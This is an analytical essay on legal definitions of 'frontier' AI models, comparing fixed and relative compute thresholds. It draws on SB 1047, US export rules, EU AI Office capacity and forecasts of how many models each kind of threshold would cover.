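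California's Senate Bill 1047 included a comparison tied to a specific year. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the definition in that version. The definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", judged by the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

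The second part was meant to keep the law from becoming obsolete as training methods improved. It compares models with each other, but its reference point is fixed, and the compute needed to meet it falls each year. The table shows this decline under the two estimates of algorithmic progress, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of three or ten each year.

| Year of training | Compute matching a 10^26 run of 2024, threefold progress | Tenfold progress |
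|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler used, the runs in the last row would cost about $2.6 million and $70,000. With fast progress, the Californian bill would have covered university laboratories within three years. A threshold set relative to the largest run would instead rise as that run grew. Both rules are relative because they compare models with each other, but the Californian one holds capability constant and lets the number of covered developers grow.

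The words "in 2024" greatly affect how many models the second part of the definition covers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis summarises an earlier text as covering models with "similar performance capabilities", without giving a year. The natural comparison would then be with a model trained with 10^26 operations using current methods. A smaller model would rarely match that, so the second part would add few models to those the first part already covered.

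The dated version had its own weakness, because its reference model did not exist. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the training compute of the most capable models in 2024 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. No one had reported a run above 10^26. A developer would have had to estimate how a hypothetical model would have scored on benchmarks, then forecast whether its own unfinished model would do as well. It would also have had to estimate the hypothetical model's scores on new benchmarks as they came into common use.

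After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the comparison with a cost condition. In the final version, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. The comparison had added models below the compute threshold, but the cost condition could only exclude models above it. From January 2027, a state agency would have set the compute figure, while the $100 million would have stayed in the statute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered.

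The compute needed to meet a cost condition also rises automatically as prices fall, although the drafters may not have thought of the condition as a relative threshold. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the smallest run that costs $100 million grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. The largest runs grow much faster, so the cost condition would have slowed the growth in the number of covered models without stopping it. Anyone can easily look up cloud prices, unlike the size of the largest training run.

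### Open models and familiar models as references

The United States briefly had a rule that used the most powerful open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, as a reference. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The rule covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. It excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

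The exemption makes sense for an export control, because blocking the export of a model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better one for free. Suppose that "powerful" is measured by compute and that run C, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is the most powerful open model on the invented list. The rule would restrict A and B. If someone then published the weights of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP run, the rule would restrict only A. The reference could only go up, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

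Officials and exporters can test an open-weight model themselves, so they don't depend on a competitor's estimate, as they would if the reference were the largest run. But any company can move the reference by publishing a strong model, including companies in the countries the control targets. The rule never operated in full. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

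A definition can also use a regulator's knowledge as its reference point. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions that separate well-understood models from unfamiliar ones, as the Toxic Substances Control Act does for chemicals. Under that act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any chemical not on the list is new, and a manufacturer needs permission before making it. Under a similar rule for AI, models would leave the frontier category once officials understood their capabilities and risks. This resembles a compute threshold set at the largest training run that evaluators have cleared.

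The comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because a chemical is either on the list or not, whereas a new model is always somewhat like earlier ones. Someone has to decide how much likeness is enough. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, point to the Food and Drug Administration, which already makes that kind of decision. It gives a generic drug a lighter review if the manufacturer shows that the drug is similar enough to an approved one. However, the FDA can test a generic against a single approved product, while an AI regulator would need an agreed way to tell when two models are similar in risk.

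### Federal definitions and the call for a moving one

American federal proposals have mostly gone back to fixed numbers. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), the FRONTIER Act in Congress and the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would both use 10^26 operations. A June 2026 executive order instead has officials designate the models it covers. A developer knows exactly where it stands once officials have made a designation, but until then it can only guess how they will use their discretion.

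President Biden's 2023 executive order combined the two methods. It described dual-use foundation models broadly, by their ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, and directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied until the department did so. Heim and Koessler note that this threshold was above every model then known, and that it was unclear whether officials would keep it there by raising it as the largest training runs grew. They thought officials should review it at least every couple of months. The order was revoked before the question was settled.

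Maldonado argues that the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis and that a definition meant for a handful of systems will soon cover far too many. It will also miss capable models that developers derive cheaply from larger ones, for instance through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision when they adopted California's language in March 2026. Reasoning models make training compute an even poorer measure because they spend much of their compute on answering each question. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to work with the private sector on a dynamic definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question, and to update it regularly. She cites Article 3(64) of the AI Act as proof that a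 legislature can write such a definition into law.

The proposal's two aims can conflict. A definition based on dangerous capabilities covers every model that has them, and that number grows as training gets cheaper. A definition limited to a relatively small number of frontier models has to leave out some that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier. Article 3(64), at least as the Commission reads it, is the second kind, so it is a better precedent for moving the threshold than for tying it to particular risks. The proposed agency process could use either definition, and Maldonado does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

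### Notice and updating in American law

A US federal agency's regulation must describe what it covers concretely enough to give notice to the people it applies to, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain. A developer cannot comply with a relative threshold such as "one tenth of the largest run" unless somebody tells it how large that run was, whereas it can compare its training compute directly with a fixed threshold such as 10^26. A vague definition leads cautious companies to take on duties that don't apply to them and others to miss duties that do.

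Federal law makes it difficult for a regulation to rely on an outside list of training runs, such as a research organisation's database, to identify the largest one. When an agency adopts an outside technical standard in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference, it must state which version it is adopting, and the regulation cannot change automatically when the standard does. A regulation that adopted the January version of a database would still refer to that version after the organisation updated the database in June.

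Congress has more freedom to refer to outside documents that change over time. Van Arsdale and Frazier give the example of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work, including its future editions. In another law, Congress turned a private organisation's toy-safety standards into federal ones and required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt later revisions. A statute could refer to a register of training runs in the same way.

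It is less clear how far this obstacle reaches, because the restriction concerns standards written outside the agency. A regulation that stated the formula, including k and the date of calculation, and required the agency to publish the result each quarter would be closer to the consumer-loan limit that rises with a price index. The weakness of this approach is that no public body yet publishes the size of the largest training run, whereas a government statistical agency publishes the price index on a known schedule.

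If the agency instead has to issue a new regulation for each change, it will fall behind. The usual procedure requires it to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The White House may also review important rules, which typically adds months. The Department of Transportation estimates that its rules take a year and a half on average, and the Food and Drug Administration estimates three and a half years. In a year and a half, the compute used in the largest run grows about tenfold, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run (k = 10) would fall to a hundredth (k = 100).

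*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure no longer reflected what computers could do, and the controls were ineffective for several years. Automatic adjustment would have made the repeated amendments unnecessary, but it would not have prevented this later failure.

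Agencies may skip the comment procedure for "good cause", for example when the delay would defeat the purpose of the law. For decades, the federal government relied on this exception to issue weekly limits on the sale of certain farm products, because it could not predict the weather and the market more than a month ahead. A federal appeals court considered this practice in *Riverbend Farms* (1992). A quarterly threshold that depends on other companies' training runs is similarly unpredictable, but a court might not consider it as urgent. Congress could remove the doubt by writing a faster procedure into the statute.

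A federal law with a relative threshold would have to clearly authorise an agency to calculate the figure. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* imagines a federal law that uses the May 2024 wording of SB 1047 but doesn't tell an agency to work out how much compute that wording implies in a given year. Developers could then challenge any number the agency chose. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance, and deciding which AI models to regulate could well be one.

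According to Van Arsdale and Frazier, a law that gives an agency specific guidance is less exposed to the objection that Congress has handed over its legislative power. A statute could provide that guidance by fixing k, the reference run and the schedule, so that the agency would only have to measure and publish. However, if compute became a poor measure, the agency could adjust the number but would have to go back to Congress to use a different test.

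## Does a relative threshold keep the number of covered models steady?

The main argument for a relative threshold is that it should keep the number of covered models roughly constant. Under a fixed threshold, that number grows every year, and a regulator whose staff doesn't grow as fast has less time for each model. Two forecasts from spring 2025, one by Kumar and Manning and one by Epoch AI, estimate the number under both kinds of threshold. In both forecasts, the count grows far more slowly under a relative threshold than under a fixed one, but the count under a relative threshold could still turn out several times higher or lower than expected.

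### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning estimate how much compute the world will use for AI and then divide it up, rather than asking how many companies will train large models. They assume the total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Companies use part of it to run finished models for customers, so Kumar and Manning estimate the share that goes to training, and then how much of a year's training compute the largest model takes. Outsiders can't observe this last share directly, so Kumar and Manning use a wide range, from 5 to 50 per cent.

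The remaining compute goes to smaller models. Kumar and Manning use data from 2017 to 2023 to estimate how developers split it among models of different sizes. Dividing the compute in each size class by the size of the models in that class gives the number of models.

For example, suppose that developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest model takes 16 per cent of it, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the total goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest, and that these models average 6 × 10^26 FLOP. About 15 models would then fall within that range.

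Kumar and Manning's median forecast for a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run (k = 10) is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expect 165 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the American threshold of 10^26 (45 to 148).

Comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference, because 165 is a running total of every model that has ever passed 10^25 FLOP, whereas 15 counts only one year's models. Kumar and Manning's total for the European threshold rises by about 48 models in 2028. The fixed threshold would therefore cover about 48 new models that year and the relative one about 15, a ratio of roughly three to one instead of eleven to one.

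Kumar and Manning also checked their model against the recent past. Developers released 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The average is about 13, close to the forecast for later years, but the yearly count is much less steady. It nearly tripled in one year and then fell by two-fifths over the next two. The check is also not fully independent, because the data used to estimate the split between model sizes include the same four years.

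### Why the frontier's size cancels out

The simplified calculation below shows why the number of covered models does not grow as the largest training run grows. Kumar and Manning give a version of it in an appendix, but this one uses a slightly different average model size, so its results are not theirs.

Let T be a year's total training compute and s the share taken by the largest model, which therefore uses sT. Suppose that model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many models use between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's compute as use between a tenth and all of it. Each order of magnitude further down then has the same number of models but only a tenth of the compute. The top order accounts for about 90 per cent of the total, or 0.9T. The average model in it uses about 0.39 times as much compute as the largest, or 0.39sT. The number of models within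 one order of magnitude of the largest is

N = 0.9T / (0.39 × sT) = 0.9 / 0.39s ≈ 2.3 / s.

T is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. If every developer trains models five times as large next year, the largest run and the threshold both rise fivefold, and the same number of models qualifies. The count depends only on s, the largest model's share. It is about 15 when s is 16 per cent, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale. At the ends of the range, it is 46 when s is 5 per cent and 5 when s is 50 per cent. Kumar and Manning's simplified version gives 56 and 5 for the same shares.

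For other distance factors, the formula becomes N = ln(k) / s, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives the following numbers of models a year:

| Largest model's share of training compute | k = 3.2 | k = 10 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 16% | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The number of covered models depends less on k than on s. Raising k tenfold, from 3.2 to 32, triples the number, whereas varying s across its plausible range changes it tenfold. Because k has a modest effect, updating the reference run only once a quarter, as Kumar and Manning suggest, makes little difference. By the end of the quarter, k has risen from 10 to 14 or 15, and models qualify at a rate of about 17 a year instead of 15.

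In the invented example, run A used half the combined compute of runs A to G. The formula gives 4.6 models for that share, and the rule covered four. Run H then used three-quarters of the new total, for which the formula gives 3.1, and the rule covered two. The formula is only approximate with so few runs, but both its estimate and the actual count fell because one developer had taken a larger share of the compute. A relative threshold therefore keeps the count steady only while the division of compute between the leader and everyone else stays the same. Under the same rule, the count could fall to a handful if one company pulled far ahead, or rise to several dozen if many companies caught up.

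By the same arithmetic, the number of new models above a fixed threshold each year is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest run to the threshold, divided by s. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, that logarithm rises by 1.4 a year, and the number of new models rises by about 9 a year. Working back from 48 in 2028 gives about 39 new models above the European threshold in 2027 and 30 in 2026. The number of new models each year grows by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, which fits Kumar and Manning's finding that totals above fixed thresholds grow faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

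It also shows how far officials would have to raise a fixed threshold to get the same result. Each tenfold increase excludes about 15 new models a year. To reduce the number of newly covered models in 2028 from 48 to 15, the European Commission would have to raise its threshold to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times its present level.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar totals with a different method. It projects the compute of the largest run from hardware investment, hardware performance per dollar and training time. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year and distributes them across sizes according to the pattern since 2010. Notable models are those that set a record, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train or were historically important.

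In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models at the end of 2028, about a year after Epoch AI's forecast reaches 80. Raising the fixed threshold to 10^27 delays the growth by roughly a year, but the total still passes 100 by 2030.

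Over the same period, the number of models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by only 11 per cent a year, to 11 in 2030. It is better to compare how many models each threshold adds per year, because both numbers can be stated that way. Between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, Epoch AI's median scenario adds an average of about 78 models a year above 10^26, compared with about 9 a year above a tenth of the largest run.

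Epoch AI's figure of 11 models near the largest run is an assumption in its projection, extended from a historical trend that Epoch AI calls weak. The figure does fit Epoch AI's expectation that all training runs together will use about five times as much compute as the largest one. That makes s about 20 per cent, and 2.3 divided by 0.2 is 11.5.

The other scenarios give a much wider range. In the conservative one, only one or two developers keep up with the cost of the largest runs, and the number of models near the frontier stays at 3 a year, the median since 2010. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, money spreads across many developers, and 56 models are near the frontier in 2030. The total above 10^26 ranges from 61 to 528 across the same scenarios. The highest projection is about 9 times the lowest for the fixed threshold and about 19 times for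 the relative one.

A relative threshold is therefore easier to plan for if the trend continues, but more sensitive to changes in the industry's structure. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives its results supports this. The number of models near the frontier strongly affects how many models exceed 10^26 at first, but hardly matters by 2030, when most models above that level are far behind the leaders. Under a relative threshold, the number of models near the frontier would always affect the total.

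To test its method, Epoch AI fitted the projection to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would exceed several fixed thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 when fitted to data only up to 2019. Errors of that size matter little when the total is in the hundreds, but they would be large for a regulator expecting 11 or 15 cases a year.

The count also depends on how a model is defined and which models the data cover. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, as one model. It notes that EU guidance treats a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, more versions could count as separate models, which would raise the number of covered models under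 either kind of threshold.

Missing data affect counts under fixed thresholds more than counts under relative ones. When Epoch AI made its projection, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. Models near the frontier are usually well known, so fewer are missing from the count of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The exception is models that companies train but never announce.

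### The counts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes developers trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, the list had 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. The largest was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a relative threshold with k = 10 would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Four other models announced in the first half of 2025 have estimates above that threshold:

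| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Quality of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but still in training |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |

Five more models from those months, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are on the list without a figure. The count for the half-year is therefore between 5 and 10, and doubling it gives 10 to 20 for the year. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 falls within that range. Epoch AI's median scenario looks too low, because reaching 11 models in 2030 with growth of 11 per cent a year would imply only 6 or 7 in 2025. But the range of 10 to 20 is wide, and it assumes the second half of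 the year brought as many models as the first.

Two of the five models in the table are within 15 per cent of the threshold, and the compute estimates are much less accurate than that. In its main database, Epoch AI describes its most confident estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30, in either direction. So Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be below the threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4 × 10^25, could easily be above it.

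There is no comparable count for 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run should have grown more than sixfold since Grok 4's release. Either growth has slowed sharply or companies have trained larger models without revealing their size. The second explanation is more likely because 2026 models are much more capable. A regulator relying on public estimates would have kept its threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP for over a year, and the number of covered models would have kept growing as it does under a fixed threshold.

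The European threshold is covering more models, as forecast. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

### Whether a steady caseload is the right aim

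The workload argument is most convincing in the European Union because a single office does the work. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If those 40 people handled all 48 new models that Kumar and Manning's forecast implies for 2028, each model would have less than one person. With 15 new models, each would have nearly three. Some of these models will never reach the EU market, so the caseload would be smaller in both cases.

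These figures leave out models covered in earlier years, which remain under supervision. If officials check each model against the threshold only once, at the start of training, covered models accumulate under a relative threshold too. At 15 a year, the rule would cover 60 models from 2025 to 2028 alone, minus any that developers withdraw.

The total number of covered models stays steady only if officials repeat the test whenever the threshold rises. In that case, a record-setting model stays covered for about 20 months and one that barely qualifies drops out almost at once, so the average is about 10 months. With 15 newly covered models a year, the rule would cover about 12 at any time. If the largest run grew more slowly, this number would rise because each model would stay covered for longer. If the largest run only doubled each year, the rule would cover about 24.

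The Commission could instead hire more people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The number of new models above 10^25 each year would roughly double, from about 30 in 2026 to 66 in 2030. On these numbers, the office could keep pace with new models under the fixed threshold, although the total under supervision would grow faster.

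The EU AI Office has had trouble hiring. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, in 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160, but in 2026 the Commission still gave the figure as more than 140. Trouble filling these posts gives the office a good reason to want a predictable caseload. But if the shortage is of specialists, a steady number of models solves only part of the problem, because more capable models also need more extensive tests, and fifteen models in 2028 could well take more work than fifteen in 2025.

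The number of models may also be the wrong measure of officials' workload. Twelve developers trained the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Officials have to review a company's risk-management framework once and then check how the company applies it to each new model, so a familiar developer's tenth model should take less time than a new developer's first. In California, New York and Illinois, the heavier duties apply to developers above a revenue threshold, so the number of developers would be more useful there than the number of models. Epoch AI names the number of developers as a priority for future forecasts.

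Regulators who mainly want a constant caseload could use a rank rule. With a distance factor, the number of covered models rises when more developers approach the frontier. This makes staffing harder to plan, but it makes sense if the purpose is to supervise everyone working there.

Kumar and Manning discuss lighter duties, more regulatory capacity and a narrower scope as other ways to cope with a growing number of models. Lighter duties make a fixed threshold more workable, because officials can manage 48 models a year if each requires only a form that takes an hour to read. They save less work in the EU's present system, where a developer above 10^25 can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and officials have to assess the evidence. As the threshold falls further behind the frontier, more developers have a good case for exemption, so officials spend more time on the models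 that least need supervision.

A regulator could also combine the two kinds of threshold. Developers would notify the office of every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute and report serious incidents, but only models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would face full evaluations and audits. In 2028, on Kumar and Manning's forecast, this would mean about 48 short notifications and 15 detailed reviews. It would save work by giving little scrutiny to the 33 models between the two thresholds. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a model becomes safer when others overtake it, which neither forecast addresses.

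## Does a model become less dangerous when a larger one is trained?

In the invented example, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run stopped covering B when H finished, even though B's capabilities had not changed. This is the main objection to relative thresholds. The American state laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as Maldonado notes, and neither depends on how far a model is behind its largest competitor. Supporters of a rising threshold have several replies, which work better for some dangers than for others. The faster the threshold rises, the more those replies have to justify.

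### How fast a relative threshold loosens

The frontier here means the largest training run so far. Suppose that it grows by a factor of g each year, and that a new run sets the record with M operations. The threshold on that day is M/k. After t years, the largest run is M × g^t and the threshold is M × g^t / k. The old record holder drops out when the threshold reaches M, which happens when g^t = k. It therefore stays covered for

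t = ln k / ln g years.

With k = 10 and g = 5, this is 1.43 years, the 17 months given earlier. If the frontier only doubled each year, it would be 40 months. The coverage time is proportional to the logarithm of k, so doubling it requires squaring k. With g still at 5, k = 100 gives 34 months.

Runs that did not set the record fall below the threshold sooner. If a run used a fraction f of the largest run's compute, the formula becomes ln(kf) / ln g. With fivefold growth and no sudden jumps, run A on the invented list would stay covered for 17 months, B for a year, C for six and a half months and D for about six weeks.

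Training compute alone understates the change, because training methods also improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so does the effective compute of the largest model that falls below a fixed threshold. Under a relative threshold, the compute a developer can use without being covered also grows fivefold each year, so the effective compute of the largest exempt model grows 15-fold. To hold the ability of exempt models constant, a regulator would have to lower the compute threshold to a third of its previous level each year.

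The table shows how long it takes before an exempt model can match today's record holder, if the threshold starts at a tenth of the record and the frontier grows fivefold a year.

| How the threshold changes | Exempt model matches today's record, threefold efficiency gains | Tenfold efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold a year (relative, k = 10) | 10 months | 7 months |
| Doubles each year | 15 months | 9 months |
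| Stays fixed | 25 months | 12 months |
| Falls threefold a year | Never | 23 months |

In the first row, exempt models improve at the same rate as the frontier and stay about ten months behind it. The record holder stays covered for 17 months. For the last seven, its developer has duties that a competitor with an equally capable new model does not have.

GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Threefold yearly efficiency gains over the 34 months between them multiply that by about 22, so effective compute grew roughly 1,500-fold. Exempt models would make another gain of that size in 2.7 years under the relative threshold, and in 6.7 years under a fixed one.

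These figures are only rough. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute in rules, because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to base it on or when in a model's life to measure it. The calculation also assumes that better methods reach every developer at once. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, which would put exempt models further behind. But developers can also derive a small model from a larger one for a fraction of its cost, which would narrow the gap.

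*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trainable below the threshold must not become dangerous. Efficiency improvements already make the second condition harder to meet under a fixed threshold. A relative threshold makes it harder still, because the effective compute of exempt models grows five times faster than under a fixed threshold.

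### The same model, eighteen months later

Suppose that eighteen months after B, another developer trains an identical model, using the same data, methods and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. When B appeared, the threshold was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so B's developer had to evaluate it, assess the risks and protect its files. Training H has since raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the second developer has to do none of this. If B could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the second model can too.

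A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover both, but it could still treat equally capable models differently. After eighteen months of threefold efficiency gains, the second developer could match B with about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Maldonado makes this criticism of the fixed thresholds in current law, under which models with identical capabilities may face different rules. The relative threshold adds a second inconsistency, because it exempts even a developer that used the old methods and the full amount of compute.

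Safety regulators in other industries usually state acceptable risk in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, and these limits stay the same for an existing reactor when someone builds a larger one.

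Koessler and colleagues do not want compute thresholds to play this role. They treat compute as an initial filter and would use risk estimates mainly to help set limits on capability. A filter does not have to define how much risk is acceptable, so it can reasonably move if the reasons for examining models change. But it still needs to pick out models whose risk might exceed the limit, and the twin is as likely to exceed it as B was.

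However, the twin may add less risk than B did. One example of a risk threshold from Koessler and colleagues limits how much an AI system may *increase* the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. If anyone who wants B's abilities can already get them, the twin increases that likelihood only slightly. This is a good reason to treat the two models differently, but risk can accumulate if a regulator applies it repeatedly. If each new exempt model raises the chance of a successful biological attack by 0.01 percentage points compared with the models before it, no single release looks important, but a hundred of them raise it by a full percentage point.

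### Why new dangers appear first in large models

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, defends a threshold that rises over time. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model yet has but one may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Such abilities will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented compute, so a regulator can set the threshold between one generation of models and the next (above GPT-4 and below GPT-5 in the article's example) and require tests of every model above it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator raises the threshold and repeats the process. Small companies never have to pay to test models that foreseeably pose no such risk.

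Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the largest models reach new levels of performance first. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute. Cheaper chips and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year.

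Suppose a large company, a smaller one and an individual each spend a constant amount on training, and a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first, the smaller one later and the individual last. By then, the large company's models are far beyond it. In practice, the leading companies have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

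The argument that new dangers appear first near the frontier is strong for general-purpose models. The main exceptions are specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

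But it justifies examining each new record holder, and gives little reason to exempt the old ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", because the access effect then brings the same abilities within reach of others. Suppose evaluators find that H can give real help in making a weapon. Under *Transformer*'s procedure, the regulator would stop raising the threshold, since it rises only when tests find nothing. If the threshold is instead M(t)/k and the largest training run grows fivefold a year, another model of H's size becomes exempt after 17 months, and a model of H's ability after about 10. The automatic formula therefore helps regulators discover a new danger but is a poor way to control it afterwards. *Transformer*'s article leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long term.

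### What people learn about older models

Heim and Koessler give another reason to expect thresholds to rise. Regulators now impose duties on large models because those models might be dangerous. As people use and study a generation of models, some of the uncertainty goes away. After eighteen months, evaluators know far more about B than they did when its developer finished it, and if they have found nothing alarming, it makes sense for them to turn to H.

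This only works if somebody has studied B properly. Heim and Koessler point out that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, so tests may miss many of the abilities that matter. Pilz and colleagues add that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after the public, including people who want to misuse the model, has access to it. If competitors spend more, the threshold M(t)/k rises just as fast whether evaluators have studied B for a year or not at all.

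Heim and Koessler doubt that fine-tuning and similar enhancements after training will let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of these enhancements work better on larger models. If they are right, B's position relative to H will stay about the same. But eighteen months later, B might still be able to do things that evaluators did not see when they tested it. Since a relative threshold depends only on position, it would exempt B when the original test results had become less reliable.

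Evaluators can apply what they learn about B to the twin only if they know the two are similar. Exempt developers don't have to report anything, so the regulator may not know what data or methods they used.

### Dangers that depend on the defender's lead

Heim and Koessler also argue that the pace of efficiency improvements sets only the upper limit on how fast a regulator should lower the threshold. If society gets better at coping with attacks and failures, a model with a given level of ability does less harm, and the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. The right threshold also depends on how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, and on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

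These factors can also justify a lower threshold. Heim and Koessler allow that a threshold well below the frontier could be warranted if society adapts too slowly to increasingly able models. For a relative threshold to keep risk constant, adaptation would have to offset a 15-fold annual increase in the effective compute of exempt models. Heim and Koessler don't offer a way to measure adaptation, and it is hard to see how anyone could express it in terms of effective compute. A regulator that uses the formula therefore assumes a rate of adaptation it cannot check.

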